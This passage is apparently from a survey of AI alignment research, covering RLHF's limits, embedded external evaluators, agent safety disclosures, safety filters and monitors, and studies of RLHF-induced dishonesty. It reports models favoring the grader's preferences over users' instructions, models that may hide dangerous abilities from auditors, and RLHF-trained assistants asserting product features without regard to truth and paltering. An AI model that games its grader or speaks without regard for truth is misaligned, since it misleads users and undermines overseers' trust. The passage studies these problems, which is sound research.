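Without the contract, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both end up with −2. With the contract, a player facing a cooperator gets −1 for cooperating and −1.5 for defecting. Against a defector, she gets −1.5 for cooperating and −2 for defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases, and any payment above 1 would have the same effect. Both players have reason to sign because they expect −1 with the contract and −2 without it.

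Christoffersen and colleagues proved a general version for games of any length in which every player sees the full state. One player proposes a contract, and each of the others can veto it. If the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain by changing strategy alone at any point in the game, which rules out empty threats.

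The total may be divided very unevenly. In the prisoner's dilemma, the proposer can add a fee of 1 for signing. The other player then ends up with −2, which she would have had anyway, and the proposer gets 0. The proof shows that the proposer always takes the whole gain. Letting several players propose does not fix this, because the best total is then no longer guaranteed. Designers who want a fairer split have to cap the payments, which may reduce the total.

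The experiments used five games with two, four or eight agents. In one, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, and cleaning earns nothing. A contract lets agents give reward to others for each piece of garbage they remove. In another, an ambulance loses 100 points for every moment it is stuck behind cars that lose 1 each, and it can give them points to let it through. Agents trained separately, or allowed to give each other gifts without a binding agreement, generally did much worse than agents with contracts.

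In the harder games, agents given standard training sometimes settled on poor contracts. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore first trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts, so that they learned what each contract was worth, and then let them choose. This method usually matched or beat a single controller trained to run all the agents for the common good. The exceptions were an investment game, where the single controller did better, and a two-agent game with so much food that there was little conflict to resolve.

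These contracts avoid most of the difficulties that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield described in 2018. The general theorem allows a payment for every combination of state and actions, which is close to the complete contract they thought nobody could write. The software also changes the rewards directly, so no agent can break a contract. In the experiments, the researchers designed each contract by hand and left a single number for the agents to choose. The work shows that enforceable contracts can make selfish agents cooperate, but it leaves open who would write and enforce them outside a simulation.

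### The limits of human feedback

By 2023, companies were writing most of their "contracts" with language models through RLHF. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, surveyed what could go wrong. The 32 authors included Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Sadigh and several others from CHAI. They divided the problems by stage:

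- Human feedback: raters get tired and make mistakes, may not represent the public, and can't reliably judge work that is too hard for them to check.
- The reward model, which learns to predict the ratings: it may generalize badly, and a single reward function can't represent people who disagree.
- The policy, meaning the model that developers train to score well: it may exploit errors in the reward model, or behave badly in situations that training did not cover.

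They also separated tractable problems, which better RLHF can solve, from fundamental ones, which need some other method or safeguards outside the training process. For example, careless rating is tractable, but the risk that a persuasive answer misleads raters is fundamental.

Several of these problems have since changed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) already described training in which an AI model supplies the ratings. This saves human labor but raises the question of who checks the rating model. Slocum and colleagues' method for keeping minority answers partly addresses the disagreement problem, and Fisac has worked on collecting feedback after outcomes are known. Models still tend to exploit the grader. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favored the grader's preferences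 over users' instructions as reinforcement learning continued.

### How much should outside auditors see?

If training can't guarantee good behavior, someone has to check the trained model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors usually had too little access to do this well. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model questions and read its answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internal workings and retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers the company's data, documents, internal test results and plans for using the model.

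When a model refuses a dangerous request, an auditor who sees only the refusal can't tell whether the model lacks the dangerous ability or has it but has learned not to show it. Retraining the model slightly may show which, and company records might show that staff had already found the problem. Hadfield-Menell's group also does its own adversarial testing, looking for failures that ordinary tests miss.

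Companies have reasons to refuse auditors deeper access. Each outsider with access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, adds a way someone could steal them, and a developer's training methods are among its most valuable secrets. Casper and colleagues answered that auditors could work through restricted interfaces or on company premises, under legal duties of confidentiality. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access carries fewer risks, and auditors see the answers the system would give in practice. This position is compatible with the case for deeper access, but it requires auditors to explain when black-box testing is not enough.

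Apollo Research, which tests models for attempts to evade human control, took up that burden. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) links to the 2024 paper, which Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, co-wrote. Apollo argued that testing a finished model comes too late if the company has already been using it internally, and that many risks depend on the company's own procedures, which can't be uncovered by questioning the model.

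By then Anthropic had promised to let evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced employee-like access for a team from the nonprofit METR. The six team members have company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions.

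The first results came three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This gave readers the openness about auditors' access that Casper and colleagues had asked for, though they still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

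OpenAI followed on November 16. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert control during training, testing and internal use. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

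OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. He thought the program might still satisfy the White House accord in which AI companies had pledged to work with independent auditors.

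These agreements are incomplete contracts too. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. An evaluator who disagrees with a company about a redaction has little comparable to the courts and custom that a mover can rely on when she finds a vase in her path.

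### When the test itself is unreliable

Access also helps only if auditors' tests measure what they are meant to measure. Researchers often give language models questionnaires designed for people and conclude that a model's values resemble those of a particular country. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions behind this practice: that the result reflects the model rather than how researchers ask, that agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model take a given culture's point of view.

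All three held up poorly. Changing the format of the questions shifted the answers substantially, results on some cultural dimensions did not predict results on others, and models responded erratically when told to represent a culture. Khan and colleagues also showed that a researcher could reach a misleading conclusion by choosing a narrow set of tests. This complicates the work on minority preferences, because a company that sets out to represent more views needs a way to tell whether it has succeeded, and a single survey is weak evidence.

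### What developers disclose

Most outsiders have no special access and depend on what companies publish. Hadfield-Menell and fourteen coauthors created the first public database of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), they found that developers gave much more detail about what their agents could do than about how they managed the risks.

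The newest edition has a different team, which does not include Hadfield-Menell, though Casper is again one of its leaders. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, started with 95 candidates and kept 30 widely used or commercially important agents that ordinary users could use for general tasks. Seven authors filled in 45 items of information on each agent, using public documents and correspondence with developers, and other team members checked the entries. The team did not test the agents. Each company had four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments.

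Eight of the 45 items concern safety, evaluation and social impact. Across the 30 agents, that makes 240 entries, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them.

| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

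Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents, and the team found no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had their own safety reports, rather than reports on the underlying language model. The team found information on all eight items only for Anthropic's Claude Code, and on just one item each for the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus. Four agents that act autonomously had no documented way for a user to stop them, which is a practical case of the problem studied in the off-switch game.

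A company with an empty entry may have done safety work without publishing it. The index also stops at the end of 2025, before the access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which already disclosed more than most developers. The largest gaps were among companies that build business agents on other firms' models and leave some of the safeguards to their customers.

### How much evidence should regulation require?

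Supporters of "evidence-based AI policy" want lawmakers to act on demonstrated risks. Rules based on speculation may target the wrong danger, burden useful research, and be hard to repeal once companies have adapted to them. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and 18 other researchers argued for policy grounded in science. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, establish what the evidence shows.

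In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agreed that policymakers need evidence but warned against setting too high a standard for it. A strict standard leads governments to neglect risks that are harder to study. Companies also control much of the evidence. The tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more research to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues concluded that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence. They set out 15 goals, including registration of models, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and found that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US all had substantial room to adopt more of them.

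The historical comparison shows that calls for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that today's calls are insincere. It is also imperfect, because strong evidence against tobacco already existed by 1965, whereas researchers are still deciding what to measure for some AI risks. The case for disclosure rules does not depend on the comparison, since people who doubt that AI is dangerous and people who fear it would both learn from incident reports. Bommasani and his co-authors also want policy to help generate evidence. The disagreement is over what governments should do before the evidence arrives, especially about harms that would be hard to reverse.

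Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group has also borrowed from contract law. It lists a 2022 paper by Yew and Hadfield-Menell on "penalty defaults" for AI harms. A penalty default fills a gap in a contract with a term the better-informed party would dislike, which gives that party a reason to reveal what it knows.

On April 30, 2026, Hadfield-Menell moderated a panel on alignment at MIT with speakers from the university, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. According to Diehl's *The crucial human component in computing and AI* (2026), his questions included who decides which values go into an ethical framework, and how to allow for distortion when those values pass from a user to a machine. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, compared a well-designed AI system to a judge, who should have good character but still interpret the rules.

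## Jaime Fernández Fisac at Princeton: safety guarantees for robots and chatbots

Fisac directs the Safe Robotics Laboratory at Princeton. Earlier, he worked at Waymo on how self-driving cars should plan around other people on the road. His lab now studies AI assistants as well as robots and cars. In 2023 he co-founded Vault Robotics, a startup that is developing delivery robots. He is an inaugural member of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. He was program co-chair of its 2026 conference, its first with peer review.

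The Safe Robotics Lab wants safety to mean "more than a low probability of failure". This standard is demanding because Fisac expects every model of the world to be wrong somewhere. In a 2022 Princeton Engineering profile, *To guarantee safety, these robots dance the bolero*, he said of the gap between model and reality that "it's going to show up at the least convenient time". His approach to this problem draws on his training in control theory.

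### Safety filters

A safety filter lets a system act freely until harm would become unavoidable, then takes over. It has three parts:

- a fallback, which ignores the task and only tries to avoid disaster, for example by braking as hard as possible;
- a monitor, which checks whether the fallback would still work after the system's next action;
- a switching rule, which allows the action if it passes the check and otherwise uses the fallback.

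Suppose a car is moving at 20 meters per second toward a parked truck, and its brakes can slow it by 5 meters per second every second. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 meters to stop. The filter checks once a second whether the car may keep cruising.

| Distance to the truck | Gap left if the car brakes now | Gap left if it cruises for one more second, then brakes | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
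| 70 m | 30 m | 10 m | Keep cruising |
| 55 m | 15 m | −5 m | Brake |
| 35 m | −5 m | −25 m | Brake, but too late |

In the second row, another second of cruising would not itself cause a crash, but it would make one inevitable. A monitor that checked only one second ahead would let the car continue. A car that starts in a safe position and follows the filter never reaches the third row.

When people are involved, the filter plans for a game against an imaginary opponent. The machine tries to keep its smallest future gap as large as possible, and the opponent chooses the human's actions to make that gap as small as possible. In symbols, the value of a state z is

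V(z) = max over the machine's policies, min over the human's policies, of the smallest safety margin at any future time.

A state is safe if V(z) is at least 0. In the table, V equals the value in the second column because the truck cannot move. If the truck were moving and might brake suddenly, V would have to allow for the braking.

In an assistance game, the robot assigns a probability to each goal a person might have and chooses the action that does best on average across those goals. A safety filter ignores probabilities and guards against every human action the designer considers possible. If the list of actions is too long, the car barely moves, and if it is too short, the guarantee covers too little. Engineers without good models of people have usually planned for the worst case. At Berkeley, Andrea Bajcsy worked on using predictions of human movement to shorten the list.

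### From cars to conversations

Bajcsy, who is at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, has worked with Fisac to extend safety filters to systems that learn a model of the world from data. Three of Fisac's students worked with her on a 2023 paper about robots that keep learning while they interact with people, and one of them, Ken Nakamura, moved to Carnegie Mellon for his PhD, according to the Safe Robotics Lab.

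In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) proposed putting a filter around a chatbot. In their example, a child asks for help preparing food. Telling the child to take a bowl is harmless in itself, but a few turns later the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave. A filter that predicted this would change the instruction to "take a microwave-safe bowl".

Bajcsy and Fisac separate what people value, which the system should pursue, from what people need, which it must never violate. CIRL puts everything into one reward, so a large enough benefit can outweigh an injury, which a filter does not allow. Designers still have to define what counts as a violation, and Bajcsy and Fisac list several sources for that definition: rules set by society, a language model's common sense, direct statements from the user (such as an allergy), and needs that the system infers from the user's behavior.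 Inferring needs from behavior brings back the inference problem from assistance games.

Their main theorem is that if the fallback passes the monitor's check at the start, and the person never acts outside the assumed range, the filtered system never enters a state that it recognizes as a failure. This holds whatever the underlying chatbot does. The fallback doesn't have to be good, since a poor one only makes the filter intervene more often. But the guarantee depends on the monitor correctly predicting whether the fallback will work, and on the system recognizing harm. Unlike a car, which can detect a collision, a chatbot may not detect that it has hurt someone.

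Engineers can calculate a car's stopping distance, but they have no equation for what a child will say next. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using a language model to generate possible replies and training an adversary to pick the most dangerous. They acknowledge that learned components "will likely limit us to statistical assurances" for now. A conventional guarantee can fail only if one of its stated assumptions is false. A statistical assurance, which falls short of the lab's own standard, means that the filter works with high probability in situations like those the designers sampled, though a rare, disastrous case may still get through.

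Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, give a more general reason for doubt. They prove that when a language model can use a general-purpose computer, no algorithm can always predict whether the model will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If memory and running time are limited, prediction is possible in principle but intractable. They also show that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. These results rule out a monitor that is always right, but not one that errs only toward caution and therefore blocks some harmless actions.

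### Steering an agent back to safety

Most guardrails for language models block outputs they classify as unsafe, but refusing to act doesn't help when a car is already heading for an obstacle. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built ReGuard, a guardrail that also supplies a safe alternative. Bajcsy and Fisac jointly supervised the work.

ReGuard is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, that reads a text description of the situation. Pandya and colleagues used reinforcement learning on simulated outcomes, such as collisions, to train it when to intervene and what to do. The same guardrail can protect different models without access to their weights.

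In the main test, a model steered a simulated car past obstacles by answering multiple-choice questions. Each method below controlled the car throughout.

| Method | Reached the goal safely (%) | Failed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Controller that sees the true state of the world | 85.2 | 13.2 |
| ReGuard | 77.3 | 18.8 |
| Model trained on another model's safety judgments | 44.4 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5 | 59.4 |
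| GPT-4o | 31.7 | 68.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 22.8 | 76.8 |

ReGuard performed nearly as well as the controller with perfect information. The comparison with general-purpose models is less informative, since they had no training on the task and GPT-5 ran with almost no reasoning. A serious weakness was that ReGuard's monitor flagged only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback could not recover. The theorem depends on correctly predicting when the fallback will fail, so ReGuard is a promising guardrail, but its safety is not guaranteed.

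Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a filter around three other Llama models and compared it with LlamaGuard, a standard monitor, which they had retrained for driving. LlamaGuard had the fewest failures, but only because it ended the simulation when it detected danger, and it did not get more cars to the goal. Giving LlamaGuard a fallback hardly helped, because it had learned to detect actions that cause a crash immediately and so usually intervened too late for the car to recover.

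In a shopping test, the agent had to bring the cart's total under a $50 budget before checkout. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without any special training. The small Llama models succeeded from four or five.

In the third test, the guardrail advised a driver played by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When ReGuard intervened only in danger, the driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. For a driver told to heed only urgent advice, it rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct steering action, so it only had to find wording the driver would follow. With the second driver, it stressed the danger and put its instruction in capitals. Such emphasis is reasonable when a crash is near, but this is also training in persuasion, and Bajcsy and Fisac had warned in 2024 that someone could use this kind of planning to manipulate users.

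ReGuard needs a simulator that detects harm reliably, which few areas outside driving have. It also enforces one fixed definition of safety, a limit that *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) addresses with robot filters that accept constraints in words. These filters reduced collisions, but collision rates stayed high on a grabbing task and a wiping task when the filters used camera images.

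### Rating advice after the consequences

A safety filter prevents disasters but doesn't make ordinary advice good. Companies mostly rely on RLHF to do that, and a 2023 survey of RLHF's limits, which Hadfield-Menell co-wrote, classed misleading the raters as a fundamental problem. Fisac's group attributes part of this problem to when people give their ratings. Someone who rates shopping advice at the end of a chat has to predict how the purchase will turn out, so the assistant can get a higher rating by making them too optimistic.

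In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) moved the rating later. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the rater scores the advice after seeing a model's simulation of what the user does with it and what follows. The simulation can contain errors, but as long as it doesn't depend on what the assistant told the user, the assistant gains nothing by distorting the facts. The Safe Robotics Lab announced in April 2026 that the ACL conference had accepted the paper.

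The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. In the shopping test, a customer who wants a feature such as 8K resolution chooses among three products whose features only the assistant can see. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scores 0.8.

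Liang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and supplied the ratings, so no people took part in the training. In the main human study, 200 people used versions of Llama-3-8B trained with each method.

| Measure | Standard RLHF | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
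| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants about equally right after the chat, so a company that collected only those ratings would see no problem. The standard assistant's average score was worse than it would have been if everyone had bought nothing. Hindsight training on shopping alone also improved results on general truthfulness tests, while standard training slightly worsened results on several of them.

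Shopping is an easy case for this method, because one fact determines whether a product was suitable. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation would miss the long chains of consequences that follow some decisions. Medical or career advice would be much harder to judge this way.

### Measuring indifference to truth

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used the same standard-trained models to examine whether a model trained on immediate ratings loses track of the truth, or keeps track of it but stops reporting it. The paper uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true.

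Liang and colleagues' Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the probability a model gives a statement and whether it asserts that statement. Suppose a model gives two statements a probability of 0.9 and two others 0.1. If it asserts only the likely pair, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it asserts one from each pair, r is 0 and the index is 1. If it lies consistently, it asserts only the unlikely pair, so r is −1 and the index is again 0, because its assertions still depend on what it believes to be true. The researchers measured the model's belief by asking it a multiple-choice question and recording the probability it gave each answer.

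They changed what the assistant knew about the cheapest product and recorded how often it said that the product had the feature the customer wanted. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| What the assistant knew | Said yes before RLHF (%) | Said yes after RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| No information | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 |

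The index rose by about 0.29. The model's beliefs changed much less than its claims, so the claims had mostly stopped reflecting those beliefs. Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, also became more harmful. It lowered the score of a customer's decision by an average of 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 afterward.

The drop in honesty was largest on the task used for training. On a new set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, the four types of bullshit that Liang and colleagues tracked rose by only 8% to 10%. The training rewarded only a simulated customer's immediate satisfaction, whereas commercial developers also use other signals. The results show what this incentive does to small models, but they are weaker evidence of how much less honest finished commercial products have become.

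Liang and colleagues also tested six other models, all now old. Two were larger open models, Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B. The other four were commercial models: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini. Asking the models to reason step by step increased empty rhetoric and paltering. Telling them to serve both a user and a company increased every type, and unverified claims rose by more than 26% in both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is the divided loyalty that Hadfield-Menell took from economics in his thesis. Liang and colleagues used o3-mini to label the answers. Its labels matched those of the majority of human raters 70% to 90% of the time, but the raters barely agreed with one another, so small differences between models mean little.

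### When the person is teaching

Fisac has also kept working on the assistance game itself. The optimal solution to CIRL assumes a perfectly rational person who has agreed on a strategy with the robot beforehand. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) replaces this person with a model of human behavior from cognitive science. Hadfield-Menell was a co-author.

The robot needs a belief about the person's goal, the person needs a belief about the robot's belief, and so on without end. Fisac and colleagues stopped this regress by finding two mutually consistent rules, one for how the person acts and one for how the robot interprets her actions. The person can make mistakes. She chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value to the team and β measures how rational she is. If one action is worth 1 more than another,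 the odds that she chooses it over the other are about 3 to 1 when β is 1 and about 148 to 1 when β is 5.

In a simulated kitchen with four recipes and β at 5, the person and robot made the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% when the robot used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. With β at 1, the figures were 29% and 24%, so the method needs a fairly rational person. Several pairs of rules can also fit. If a blue button could mean "bring the blue object" or "bring the red one", either convention works, but only if the person and robot both use it.

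Even the faster 2018 algorithm is too slow to run on a working robot, so Lazarski and Fisac looked for games in which one round of this reasoning is enough. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, the person first. She wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong block scores −1.

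Suppose she wants the wide shape, but the robot gives it a probability b of only 0.2. She puts her block at the side. A literal robot, which assumes that she acts as if alone, reasons that someone who wants the wide shape would always do this, while someone who wants the tall one would do it half the time. Bayes' rule gives

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b),

which is 0.33 when b is 0.2. The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. Starting on top would not help her, because the robot would then be sure that she wanted the tall shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, nothing she does on this turn can get her the wide shape, even if she is perfectly rational.

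A pragmatic robot assumes that she has thought about how a literal robot would respond. That imagined robot usually picks the action it thinks is best but sometimes picks the other. With its rationality set to 1, her options have these expected rewards:

| Her goal | Put her block at the side | Put her block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to start on top, so a block at the side means she wants the wide one. As her rationality increases, the robot's belief in the wide shape approaches 1, and it builds what she wants. Signaling this way doesn't worsen her result, because either first move can lead to a perfect tall shape. Lazarski and Fisac call the robot corrigible because she can steer it to either goal whatever it believed at first. This kind of corrigibility is narrower than accepting shutdown,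 since the true goal must be one of those the robot considers.

The result depends on her being close to perfectly rational. By the same formulas, the robot's belief reaches 0.71 if her β is 5 but only 0.31 if her β is 1, which is too low for the robot to build the right shape. The method also covers only games in which every goal has its own signal and signaling carries no penalty. Their algorithm quickly checks whether a game qualifies. All the results are calculations, and no one has built anything with this robot.

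Two Berkeley researchers had already questioned whether robots should assume that people are teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) proved that a pragmatic robot, which makes that assumption, never does better with a person who isn't teaching than a literal robot does with one who is. They then used data from 60 people who moved through a grid of colored tiles, some safe and some that lost them points. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did badly when people were just pursuing points. More surprisingly, the literal robot did at least as well as the pragmatic one even when people were trying to teach. Only 70% of the people trying to teach fitted the teaching model better than the literal one, but this explained only part of the pragmatic robot's poor results.

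Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what a person does, and so gives her more control, however accurate its model of her is. The block example shows a drawback of this control. Suppose one person in five wants the wide shape and nobody is teaching. The literal robot always builds the tall shape and is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic robot satisfies everyone who wants the wide shape but misreads half of those who want the tall one, so it is right only 60% of the time. However, people who want the tall shape can fix this by learning to start on top, while those who want the wide one can do nothing to change what the literal robot builds. Fisac's case therefore depends on people discovering the convention, and Milli and Dragan's data give some reason to doubt that they will do so unaided.
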